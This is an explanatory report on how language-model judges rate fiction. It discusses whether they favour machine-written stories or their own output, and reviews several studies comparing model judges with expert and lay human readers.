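# Language-model judges' preference for machine-written fiction and for their own writing

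## What it means for a judge to favor machine writing

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. People mostly use these models to write, but researchers and developers also use them to grade writing. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, and proposed it as a cheap substitute for human raters of chatbot answers. The practice has since spread to short stories and poems. Model judges now rank models on their creative writing, and their scores are also used to train other models to write.

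Ranking and training with a language-model judge both assume that the judge is impartial about who wrote the text. If judges favor machine prose, rankings will overrate machines relative to human authors, and training will push models toward whatever the judges reward. This preference can take several forms, and the same scores can seem to support any of them.

### How a model judge works

A model judge is a language model that receives a text and instructions for grading it. It needs no special training. In single-answer grading, as Zheng and colleagues call it, the judge receives one text and returns a number. They prompt the judge to evaluate the text impartially, considering its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then to write a short explanation and finally to give a rating from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two texts, labeled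 A and B, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

Prompts for fiction follow the same pattern with more literary instructions. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes one written for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The judge is to act as an expert who dislikes clichés and explicit philosophical musing but has no preference among themes. It must write a critique that cites particular lines, then give a score from 0 to 100, precise enough that a difference of one or two points is meaningful.

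Researchers can also examine the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible verdict. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, averaged the ratings on a five-point scale, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. When the model compares two texts, a researcher can divide the probability of "A" by the combined probability of "A" and "B". This distinguishes a judge that barely chose A from one that chose it with near certainty, although both print the same letter.

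Comparing texts in pairs scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of writers. Scoring each text separately scales better, but Zheng and colleagues warn that these scores can miss small differences between two texts and can shift when a researcher swaps one judge for another.

A comparison of human and machine authors also requires blind judging. The Claude prompt above would be unsuitable because it mentions that a language model is learning to write the stories. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes a strictly blind procedure in which human and model evaluators see only the narrative, without the author's name or any other information about its source. A blind judge can still respond to traces of machine authorship in the style of the writing, and the experiments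 are designed to measure those responses.

In pairwise tests, many judges tend to pick the text in a certain position, much as some favor longer texts, so researchers show each pair twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues count a win only when the same text wins both times and otherwise record a tie. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) instead average the results of the two orders in *LitBench*, a collection of story pairs for testing judges.

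### Why models grade fiction

A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem or run code to see whether it works, but it has no comparable way to check fiction. As Fein and colleagues put it, authors who start from the same prompt may write different yet equally valid stories. Older automatic measures, which count the words a text shares with a reference text, fail on fiction because there is no correct story to compare with.

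Human readers remain the standard for judging fiction. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on training models to tell stories, repeats the familiar complaints that human evaluation is expensive and slow, and that readers' ratings agree poorly with one another. Tutone and colleagues add that such studies are hard to replicate and that the results depend on the readers' skill. Expert readers, meaning people with training in writing or literature, may not want what lay readers want. Training adds to the expense and delay because a model that learns from scores needs new ones for each batch of stories it writes, whereas a model judge can supply them immediately.

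Because fiction has no answer key, a judge's errors are also hard to see. If a judge accepts a wrong sum, anyone can find the mistake by redoing the sum, but a judge that gives a machine's story 9 and a person's story 7 may be right. Bias can be detected only as a pattern over many texts, by comparing the judge's scores with another reader's scores for the same texts.

### Three kinds of preference

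*Machine-text preference* is a judge's tendency to favor model-written text over human text more than human readers do, whichever model wrote it. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favor its own model's text more than other judges do. *Family preference* is the same tendency toward text by other models from the judge's developer or lineage, such as an older or smaller version of the judge.

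Published papers use these terms less strictly. Panickssery and colleagues define self-preference as a model's habit of rating its own text above text by other models or humans when human annotators find the quality equal. Under that definition, a judge that liked all machine prose equally would still show self-preference whenever its own text was compared with a human's. Tutone and colleagues also use "self-preference" for a judge's favor toward stories by several different models, which this report calls machine-text preference. Zheng and colleagues use the term "self-enhancement bias". Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, come closest to the definitions above because they estimate "self-bias" and "family-bias" separately. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, isolate family preference by never having a judge score its own text.

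None of these terms implies that a model knows whose text it is reading. "Preference" here means a consistent pattern in a judge's verdicts. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" in a purely empirical sense, and point out that a model can prefer text it generated without recognizing the text as its own.

An invented example shows how a preference for machine writing differs from a judge's preference for its own writing. Models A and B both write stories and act as judges. In each trial, a judge compares one machine story with one human story. Each cell gives the share of trials in which the machine story won.

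| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Text by model A | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Text by model B | 0.66 | 0.68 |

All four numbers exceed 0.5, so both judges choose machine text over human text more often than not, even when the other model wrote it. Judge B picks model A's text nearly as often as judge A does, so the 0.80 alone does not show that model A favors its own writing.

The two cells in which a model judges its own text, 0.80 and 0.68, average 0.74. The other two, 0.74 and 0.66, average 0.70. The difference, 0.04, is the own-model excess, which is the part that belongs to self-preference. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) uses the same arithmetic on larger tables, with a statistical model to test whether the excess could be due to chance.

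A single judge's measured self-preference depends on whether we compare writers or judges. Judge A gives model A's stories 0.80 and model B's 0.66, an apparent self-preference of 0.14. Judge B gives model B's stories 0.68 and model A's 0.74, an apparent bias against its own work. Both differences are misleading because model A's stories do better with both judges and may simply be better. Awuni and colleagues therefore hold the writer fixed and compare judges. Model A's stories get 0.06 more from judge A than from judge B, and model B's get 0.02 more from judge B than from judge A. Both differences are now positive. They are unequal only because judge A favors machine text slightly more overall (0.73 on average, against 0.71 for judge B), and averaging them gives 0.04 again.

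A table this small cannot show family preference, because measuring it requires at least one judge that is related to a writer but not the same model, and one that is unrelated to both. If A and B came from the same developer, the 0.74 and the 0.66 might already include some family preference, and 0.04 would then understate how much each judge favors its own writing over an unrelated model's.

### Why a human baseline comes first

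The table does not yet show that either judge is biased, because the machine stories may be better. Testing for bias requires a human baseline, meaning the choices or ratings of human readers on the same texts under the same blind conditions. If readers chose model A's stories over the human ones in 77% of trials and model B's in 67%, they would match the average of the two judges, leaving no machine-text preference to explain. If readers split evenly, the judges would on average be favoring machine text by 27 percentage points for model A's stories and 17 for model B's.

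In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested models on product descriptions, paper abstracts and film summaries. They call a model biased only if it chooses the machine-written version more often than human readers do when they aren't told which version is which. If the two rates are equal, they reason, the model could be responding to real signals of quality.

Identifying self-preference as a bias also requires the human baseline, even though the own-model excess of 0.04 is calculated only by comparing judges with each other. Suppose human readers picked model A's text in 80% of trials. Judge A, also at 80%, would match them exactly, and judge B, at 74%, would be in error. Judge A's excess would be real, but it would not be a bias.

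Judge scores without a reference can also hide a bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated judge that scores each text at 0.8 times its true quality and adds 0.25 if the text is its own. When both texts have a quality of 0.5, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40, and the favoritism is obvious. But if the judge's own text has a quality of only 0.2, it scores 0.41 while the other text still scores 0.40, so the judge looks fair.

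Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measure self-preference by comparing a judge's choices with human ones. They calculate how often the judge agreed with humans when humans preferred its text, then subtract how often it agreed when humans preferred the other text. A judge that agreed 90% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second would score 0.30. A simpler measure counts how often the judge picks its own text, but Wataoka and colleagues say this cannot demonstrate unfairness because it ignores quality.

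For tasks with right and wrong answers, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines self-preference as the excess probability that a judge favors its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior answer by another model. This definition requires knowing which answers are inferior. In fiction, only readers can establish that, so any estimate of bias depends on who the readers were.

### Perplexity

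One explanation of judges' preferences turns on how predictable a text is, and researchers measure this with perplexity. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability in light of the ones before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. Longer texts have smaller products, so perplexity corrects for length. For a text of *n* tokens,

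perplexity = P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence. Take a text of two tokens to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 0.125, its inverse is 8, and the square root of 8 is about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step. Low perplexity means predictable text. Some papers report the average logarithm of the token probabilities instead, which carries the same information with the sign reversed: a higher average means a lower perplexity.

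Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* illustrates this with the sequence "red red red red blue". A model that assigns equal probability to red, green and blue has a perplexity of 3 on this sequence. A model that assigns 80% to red and 10% to each of the other colors has a perplexity of 1.89. Similarly, the same story can be predictable for one judge and unpredictable for another. A model's own stories will usually be predictable for it, because it wrote them by picking tokens to which it assigned high probability.

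### Three explanations and what each predicts

The simplest explanation is that judges choose machine text because it is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) asks whether this explains self-preference, with strong models favoring their own answers because those answers are better. If quality explains the verdicts on fiction, human readers who don't know who wrote each story should choose the same stories at about the same rate, and expert readers should not reverse the result. A good writer should also do well with every judge. Quality would explain the gap between the two rows of the invented table, but not the own-model excess, unless each judge were better than the other at recognizing the merits of its own text.

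Judges may also favor machine writing because its style is familiar. Models have habits of vocabulary, sentence rhythm and story construction, many of them acquired in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant through example answers, preferences and rewards. Judges that went through similar training may reward those habits. If so, they should also favor text from other developers' models, most strongly when those models' habits are most like their own. A human story should also do better when rewritten in machine style with the same plot, and a machine story should do worse when its mannerisms are removed. Żatuchin describes a related test, in which researchers rewrite both competing texts into a single style and see how much self-preference remains. Such tests are hard to run cleanly because, as Zheng and colleagues observed, it is difficult to put a text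 into another model's style without changing its quality.

The predictability explanation, which Wataoka and colleagues propose, is that a judge gives higher marks to text it predicts well, meaning text with low perplexity under that judge. Self-preference would then be a by-product, since a model's own text tends to be the text it predicts best. If this is right, a judge's own text should have no advantage over other text of equal perplexity, and predictable human writing should benefit too. When two judges disagree about a story, the one that predicts it better should tend to score it higher.

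Style and predictability are hard to separate because a model is good at predicting styles it has seen often. One way to separate them is to test a judge on a famous human poem that appeared many times in its training data, which it may predict almost perfectly even though the poem sounds nothing like machine verse. The judge should rate the poem highly if predictability drives its verdicts, but familiarity should not raise the rating if machine style drives them.

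## Sixty people and sixty models write five-sentence stories

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) compares how expert readers, lay readers and model judges assessed the same very short stories, written by 60 people and 60 language models. The experts preferred the human stories, while the lay readers and model judges preferred the machine stories.

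### The task and the judges

Each writer received three cue words and had to use all of them in a creative story of at most five sentences. Psychologists often use this task to measure creativity in people. Two of the four word sets contained closely related words (stamp, letter, send; petrol, diesel, pump), and the other two contained words with little in common (gloom, payment, exist; organ, empire, comply). People and models received the same instructions, which also ruled out the obvious plot. A story using "stamp", "letter" and "send" could not be about stamping a letter and sending it.

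The human writers were amateurs from the United Kingdom, fluent in English and recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The models ranged from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the strongest available, to a version of Llama 3.2 with only one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers discarded stories with fewer than three sentences or more than seven, which left 208 by people and 223 by models, 431 in total.

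The experts, two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, rated all 431 stories, as did three model judges, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4. Ninety-six lay readers rated 273 of the stories, with five readers for each. All the judges scored creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness, and guessed whether a person or a machine had written the story. Ismayilzada and colleagues averaged the experts' scores and the models' scores separately. They used the median for the lay readers, who disagreed more among themselves, to limit the influence of outliers.

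### Opposite verdicts on the same stories

These are the average creativity ratings on the five-point scale, with the share of correct guesses about authorship:

| Judges | Human stories | Machine stories | Difference | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 1.25 for human stories | 94% |
| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | 1.19 for machine stories | 81% |
| Model judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 1.85 for machine stories | 71% |

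The size of the model judges' preference for machine stories depends on which human readers they are compared with. The model judges favored machine stories by 1.85 points and lay readers favored them by 1.19, a difference of 0.66. The difference between the model judges and the experts was 3.10 points, on a scale whose ends are four points apart.

Lay readers and model judges gave the human stories almost the same average, 2.45 and 2.41, so nearly all of the 0.66 comes from the models' higher marks for machine stories. The comparison is approximate because the lay readers rated only part of the collection.

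The three model judges came from different companies, but their ratings agreed closely. Their intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 across creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness. The judges also barely distinguished these qualities from one another. Across stories, their scores for the four qualities had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. Lay readers distinguished the qualities more, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.74.

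The experts' objection went beyond a lack of originality. Their largest gap was on effectiveness, where human stories averaged 3.87 and machine stories 2.17.

### Recognizing the author

Nobody told the experts who had written each story, but they could usually tell, and they knew from being asked to guess that some of the writers were machines. Their low marks may therefore partly reflect a dislike of machine authorship itself. Lay readers, however, guessed correctly 81% of the time and still rated the machine stories higher.

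The lay readers' comments make this more puzzling. Asked how they had told the two apart, the readers described human stories as "relatable", "simple" and "more enjoyable", and machine stories as "wordy", with "lots of pointless adjectives". They also associated human stories with everyday life and machine stories with the fantastic. Perhaps they took "creative" to mean elaborate or far-fetched, and so gave high creativity scores to stories they did not especially enjoy. That would not explain why they also rated the machine stories as more effective, at 3.33 against 2.70 for the human stories.

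The model judges agreed much less about who wrote a story (intraclass correlation 0.43) than about how good it was. If they had rated quality by first identifying the author, their disagreement about authorship should have led to more disagreement about quality. They were more likely responding to features of the text.

### Measuring novelty, surprise, diversity and complexity

To find out which features mattered, Ismayilzada and colleagues computed several measures for every story, most of them based on semantic distance. A program converts a word or passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The semantic distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so it is larger when their meanings are less alike.

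Semantic diversity is the average distance between a story and every other story written from the same three cue words. Lexical diversity measures how little repetition a story contains. It is the number of different word sequences divided by the total number, for sequences of one to five words.

Novelty and surprise both start from D, the average semantic distance among the content words of a text. For novelty, the researchers compared a story's D with the D of the whole collection:

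novelty = 2 × |D(story) − D(all stories)|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. A story therefore scores as novel if its vocabulary is unusually scattered, but also if it is unusually uniform. For surprise, they compared each sentence with the one before it. In a story of *n* sentences,

surprise = 2/(n − 1) × the sum of |D(sentence) − D(previous sentence)|

This measures changes in how scattered the vocabulary is from one sentence to the next. It is only loosely related to surprise in the ordinary sense, since a plot twist can leave D unchanged.

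The measures of complexity included the number of different words in a story, the length of its words and sentences, and the depth of its grammatical structure.

Human stories scored higher on both kinds of diversity, on surprise and on novelty, although the difference in novelty was not statistically significant for one of the four word sets. Machine stories were longer and grammatically more complex, with more nouns and adjectives. They usually had a third-person narrator, whereas people wrote almost entirely in the first or second person. Unrelated cue words made people's stories more varied but had no significant effect on the variety of the models' stories.

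Different models also used the same phrases. "In the heart of the" appeared 33 times in their 223 stories, "in the heart of a" 20 times, "the heart of a bustling" 13 times, and "once upon a time in" 11 times. No five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories, and the most frequent ones mostly contained a cue word, as in "went to the petrol station". *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found a similar pattern in more recent models. Its annotators judged machine stories to be more alike than human stories, especially when the same model had written them.

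### What predicted the ratings

Ismayilzada and colleagues then used regression, which estimates how strongly each measure predicts the ratings while holding the others constant. A positive number in the table means that stories with more of that feature got higher creativity ratings, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Measure | Experts | Lay readers | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
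| Semantic diversity | 0.56* | −0.32* | −0.58* |
| Lexical diversity | 0.09* | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Novelty | −0.03 | −0.20* | −0.21* |
| Surprise | 0.09* | −0.08 | −0.08* |
| Grammatical complexity | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Number of different words | 0.03 | 0.37* | 0.42* |

Experts rated stories higher when they differed from the rest, while lay readers and model judges rated such stories lower and favored stories with a more varied vocabulary. Ismayilzada and colleagues infer that complex wording may give untrained readers an illusion of creativity.

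The regression can't establish this because it has no term for who wrote the story. Suppose a judge ignored vocabulary and gave every machine story a 4 and every human story a 2. Because machine stories use more different words and resemble one another, the regression would make this judge appear to like rich vocabulary and dislike semantic diversity. A better test would be whether, among the human stories alone, those with more different words still got higher marks from the model judges.

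Readers also can't judge semantic diversity from a single story, because it depends on how much the story differs from the others. The experts read all 431 stories, so they could notice the recurring phrases. The lay readers rated about 14 each on average, and a model that receives every story in a fresh prompt has no others to compare it with. Part of the split between the experts and the other judges may therefore come from how many stories they had read rather than from literary training.

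Length could also account for part of the models' preference. The instructions limited the number of sentences but not words, and the machine stories were longer. Many model judges favor longer texts, whoever wrote them.

### Were the judges favoring their own families?

The 60 models that wrote stories included three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o), three versions of Anthropic's Claude, and four from Google (two Gemini models and two from its smaller Gemma series), so each of the three judges rated stories by models from its own developer. GPT-4 rated its own stories. Claude and Gemini may have done so too, but Ismayilzada and colleagues do not specify which versions acted as judges. They also combine the scores for all machine writers, so their results don't measure how much each judge favored its own model or family.

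Favoritism by related judges could have raised the average score for machine stories by at most 0.24 points. Each model wrote four stories, so the ten related models contributed at most 40 of the 223 machine stories. Each of those stories got one score from a related judge and two from unrelated judges, so related judges gave at most 40 of the 669 scores for machine stories, or about 6%. A rise of 0.24 would require favoritism to have raised every one of those scores by four points, the most that the scale allows.

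That is far less than the 1.85-point gap, and less than the 0.66 points by which the model judges exceeded the lay readers. Ismayilzada and colleagues mention models' bias toward their own output as one reason to distrust model judges, but this bias can explain only a small part of the gap, most of which applies to machine stories in general. The calculation treats only models from the same developer as relatives. The limit would be higher if it also included models trained on the output of GPT-4, Claude or Gemini.

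Other experiments with cue words do not allow this calculation. Haim, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts*, had GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each write 1,071 stories, then rate their own stories and a set of human ones. GPT-3.5 strongly favored its own stories and never gave them a 1 or a 2 out of 5. Sonnet slightly favored its own. But neither model rated the other's stories, and the human raters scored only human stories, so the results could reflect self-preference, a preference for machine text, or the models having written better stories.

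Haim and colleagues found that the newer judge, Sonnet 3.7, was no closer to human taste than GPT-3.5, though they had expected it to be. On the human stories, the correlation with human raters' scores was 0.40 for GPT-3.5 and 0.16 for Sonnet 3.7.

### Two experts, amateur writers and older models

The expert ratings came from two psychology students. They agreed well, with intraclass correlations of 0.62 to 0.90, but may share a taste that novelists or editors do not. Ismayilzada and colleagues acknowledge that professional writers might have given more reliable ratings, though they cite research in which people with intermediate expertise did as well as full experts.

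An earlier experiment had more experts and much stronger human writers. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) asked eight people who write or teach fiction how they would assess a story's creativity. They condensed the answers into 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending feels natural and earned and whether the story has meaning beneath its surface. Ten other experts, including lecturers and literary agents, applied the tests to 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and 36 by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. The models worked from one-sentence summaries of the magazine stories and expanded their drafts to nearly the same length as those stories, so length could not explain any difference in the results.

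The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average. Claude's passed 30.0%, GPT-4's 27.9% and GPT-3.5's 8.7%. When the same three models applied the tests, their answers had almost no relation to the experts' majority verdicts. Cohen's kappa was 0.035 for GPT-4, 0.016 for GPT-3.5 and −0.006 for Claude, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.41 on a similar scale.

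These results support the idea that trained readers see faults in machine fiction that model judges miss. They do not show that the models prefer machine text, because a kappa near zero does not indicate which stories the models overrated. Model judges did better when *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) gave them reference texts for comparison. The judges' choices matched human assessments on 75% of story pairs.

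The people who wrote the five-sentence stories were amateurs, a much weaker standard than *New Yorker* authors. Lay readers noticed spelling and grammar mistakes in their stories, and model judges may have marked the stories down for them. Some of the writers could also have used a chatbot. Chakrabarty and colleagues left amateurs out of their experiment partly because of an estimate that 33 to 46% of workers on such websites used language models for their tasks. If some writers did so here, it probably made the human and model stories more alike and the gaps between them smaller. But the human stories had almost no repeated phrases, which suggests that few writers did.

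Model judges do not always show a large preference for machine-written short fiction over stories by amateurs. In *Let Me Tell You a Story*, Orwig and Schacter ran experiments with the same kind of cue-word task and found that stories by people and by GPT-3 or GPT-4 did not differ in rated creativity. They tested only those two models as writers, compared with 60 in the later experiment. The AI ratings were largely consistent with the human ones.

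All 60 models date from 2024 or earlier, and many were weak writers even then, which makes the judges' average score of 4.26 out of 5 for their stories more striking. Newer models write better, and *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* notes that evaluators often find the prose of leading models more pleasing than human writing. Some of a judge's preference for such prose may therefore be deserved. But when Tutone and colleagues tested stories by five newer models, their model judge favored the machine stories on all 11 qualities it rated, while human readers saw a clear difference on only two.

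## Reddit stories against stories by five recent models

Tutone and colleagues compared human and machine stories of a few hundred words, with much stronger models as writers. Human readers rated the two sets about equally on most qualities. The model judge, Llama 3.3, rated the machine stories higher on all 11 qualities and gave every machine story a perfect 5 on six of them.

### The writers, the readers and the judge

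The human stories came from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where some users post premises and others answer with stories. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin collected about 300,000 stories from the forum for *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018). Tutone and colleagues drew 100 of these at random, without selecting for quality.

Five models wrote 20 stories each, using 100 other premises from the same forum. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral Large 3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Their instructions were to keep each story between 200 and 500 words and to vary the length.

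The readers were 115 volunteers. A website showed them one random story at a time, and they rated each from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on all 11 qualities, stopping whenever they liked. They completed 441 evaluations, about 2.2 per story. The group included professors, researchers, students and people outside universities, but their ratings are reported together, so it's not possible to tell whether expert and lay readers disagreed.

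The judge was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model that anyone can download. When the researchers first asked it for all 11 scores at once, the scores were too closely correlated to distinguish well-written but derivative stories from rough but original ones. So they asked about one quality at a time, each in a fresh prompt, and repeated the whole process three times. Each prompt contained the definition of the quality and the story, with nothing about its author. The judge returned a score, followed by a justification of at most 30 words.

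### The scores

These are the average scores for eight of the 11 qualities:

| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
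| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The readers' scores differed significantly on only two qualities, elaboration (richness of detail) and authenticity, and both differences favored the machine stories. The authenticity result is odd, because readers were judging whether a story had a heartfelt style of its own or seemed mechanical. On the other nine qualities, the readers' average scores slightly favored the machine stories, except on surprise.

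The readers may have preferred one group of stories even though the difference was not significant. The machine stories led by 0.11 points on creativity, but with so few ratings per story, the standard error is about 0.13. The data are compatible with anything from a 0.14-point lead for the human stories to a 0.36-point lead for the machine stories. Even a 0.36-point lead would be far smaller than the 1.19 points by which lay readers favored machine writing in the experiment with five-sentence stories.

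The judge scored the machine stories significantly higher than the Reddit stories on every quality. All 100 machine stories got a 5 for effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality, value and overall creativity.

### A scale with no room at the top

The contrast between the readers and the judge is smaller than the number of significant differences suggests (two for the readers and 11 for the judge). The judge's scores varied much less than the readers' on most qualities, so smaller differences could be significant. The scores for overall creativity and elaboration don't show machine-text preference. On overall creativity, the machine stories led by 0.10 with the judge and 0.11 with the readers. On elaboration, they led by 0.14 with the judge and 0.37 with the readers.

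But the gap in creativity scores might have been much wider on a longer scale. The judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 out of 5, and the machine stories led by 0.10, the most the scale allowed.

On the other nine qualities, the judge gave the machine stories a larger lead than the readers did. We can check roughly whether chance could explain this by using the published standard errors and treating the two sets of scores as independent. The difference between the two leads is more than twice its standard error for authenticity, fluency, flexibility (variety of themes and perspectives) and novelty. It is clearest for novelty, where the machine stories led by 0.70 with the judge and 0.15 with the readers. The evidence for machine-text preference is good on these four qualities and weaker on the other five.

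The judge was generous to human stories too. An average of 4.90 for creativity is possible only if at least two-thirds of the human stories also got a 5. This may be partly because the judge's instructions defined a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of the quality, whereas for readers a 5 meant excellent. A competent story can give clear evidence of imagination without being excellent.

Model judges commonly give high scores. *ConVAWG* (2026), a paper on generating artificial dialogues about violence against women and girls, reports more than 171,000 ratings by four model judges on a five-point scale. Of these, 57.5% were a 5 and 89.3% were at least a 4. Some of the systems that wrote the dialogues got more 5s than others, so the ratings still distinguished between them. Llama 3.3's ratings did not distinguish between the five story writers on the six qualities where it gave all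 their stories a 5.

Such scores would also be useless for training a model to write fiction, since they would not distinguish its better stories from its worse ones. Tutone and colleagues also worry that models learning from one another's verdicts could enter a self-reinforcing loop.

Usefulness was the only quality on which the judge's scores stayed well below the top of the scale, probably because of a flaw in the prompt. The prompt defined usefulness as whether the story was a valid response to its premise, but did not include the premise. It also instructed the judge to give a 3 if the text was too ambiguous or too short to assess. The machine stories' lead of 0.54 on usefulness is therefore not evidence that they followed their premises better.

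### No writer was a Llama model

Tutone and colleagues call their result a "systematic self-preference bias" and suggest that the judge favors text resembling its own learned patterns. But neither Llama 3.3 nor any other Meta model wrote any of the stories, so the scores show a preference for machine text, not for the judge's own writing or that of other Llama models.

Because the judge, Llama 3.3, wrote none of the stories, this experiment is more informative about a preference for machine text than one in which judges also score their own work. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and all five writers from 2025, so it could not have picked up their habits by training on their stories. It could have learned similar habits from earlier models' text or from similar post-training. That would fit the explanation that judges prefer familiar styles, but the experiment didn't test it.

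### Agreement about the human stories

A judge that overrates machine stories might still rank human stories well. To test this, Tutone and colleagues compared the judge's and readers' scores for the 100 human stories using Kendall's tau, which is based on how often the judge and the readers put two stories in the same order and how often they put them in opposite orders. Tau is 1 if they always agree, −1 if they always disagree, and 0 if they agree and disagree equally often.

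The highest value was 0.31, for elaboration. Without ties, this would mean the judge and the readers ordered about two-thirds of the pairs the same way. The value for overall creativity was 0.23. The value for surprise was 0.01, so the judge's scores gave essentially no information about which stories had surprised people. The values for effectiveness, novelty and usefulness were also too low to be statistically significant.

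Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human ratings. Each is an average of only two people's scores, so even a perfect judge would match it imperfectly. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), which trains models to retell stories, three people rated each of 200 stories, and one person's ratings had an average correlation of only 0.40 with the median of the other two. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.44 with the median of all three, while two smaller judges reached 0.25 and 0.30. These are Spearman correlations, which are usually higher than Kendall's tau on the same data, so the tau of 0.31 for elaboration may be close to what another human reader would achieve.

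Noise is a less convincing explanation for the result on surprise. The same readers rated surprise and elaboration, and the judge's scores for human stories were even closer to the maximum on elaboration (4.86) than on surprise (4.77). Unless readers disagreed far more about surprise than about elaboration, the judge was much worse at assessing surprise.

Other judges may do better on Reddit fiction. Fein and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge they tested without special training, agreed with human preferences on 73% of their story pairs.

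The judge's creativity scores also correlated with different qualities than the readers' scores did. Readers gave high creativity scores to stories they found novel, original, surprising and worth reading. The judge's creativity scores were most closely related to its scores for elaboration, and unrelated to its scores for surprise or usefulness. Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge relies more on surface features. That may be right, but correlations are hard to detect when scores are crowded near 5. The readers also rated all the qualities together, so someone who enjoyed a story could mark it up on everything. The judge had a separate prompt for each quality, which was meant to prevent this.

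Simple text statistics were no better substitutes for readers. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text does not appear word for word in a large collection of web pages, correlated at 0.07 with the readers' creativity ratings.

### Perplexity and the danger of pooling

Tutone and colleagues also measured each story's perplexity. Across all 200 stories, the judge's scores for all 11 qualities fell as perplexity rose. The correlation was moderate for originality and novelty and weak for surprise and creativity. The researchers found this inconsistent, since a text full of unexpected words might be expected to score well for surprise. The readers' scores also fell slightly as perplexity rose, with correlations of −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration.

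This correlation may not mean that judges reward text they can predict. Combining two different groups of stories can produce such a correlation even if perplexity has no effect on the scores within either group.

Human stories are usually harder for models to predict than machine stories. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) had 28 models continue published short stories one sentence at a time. For each model, the human author's sentences typically had between 2.8 and 8.8 times the perplexity of the model's own. This comparison exaggerates the gap because a model predicts its own text well. But *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that human text was also harder to predict than several models' narratives, whichever model was used to measure this.

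In an invented example, three human stories have perplexities of 16, 20 and 24 and get scores of 4, 5 and 4. Three machine stories have perplexities of 6, 8 and 10 and all get a 5. Within each group, perplexity does not predict the score, but across all six stories the rank correlation is −0.62, because the machine stories have lower perplexity and higher scores on average. Any other feature that distinguished the two groups, such as the number of spelling mistakes, would also correlate with the scores.

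An appendix to the paper analyzes the two groups separately. Among the machine stories, perplexity had a very weak positive correlation with the judge's scores. No correlation can be calculated for the six qualities on which every machine story got a 5. The machine stories therefore provide no evidence that the judge rewarded predictability.

Among the human stories, those with higher perplexity got lower scores from readers on almost every quality, especially fluency and effectiveness, and Tutone and colleagues report similar results for the judge. Pooling the human stories with the models' stories therefore can't be the whole explanation for the negative correlation.

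Mistakes in the writing could still account for it. Fan and colleagues noted many misspellings in the Reddit stories. A misspelled word is improbable to a language model, so it raises perplexity, and both readers and judges may mark a story down for it. Correcting the spelling and measuring again would help separate the effect of mistakes from the effect of unpredictability.

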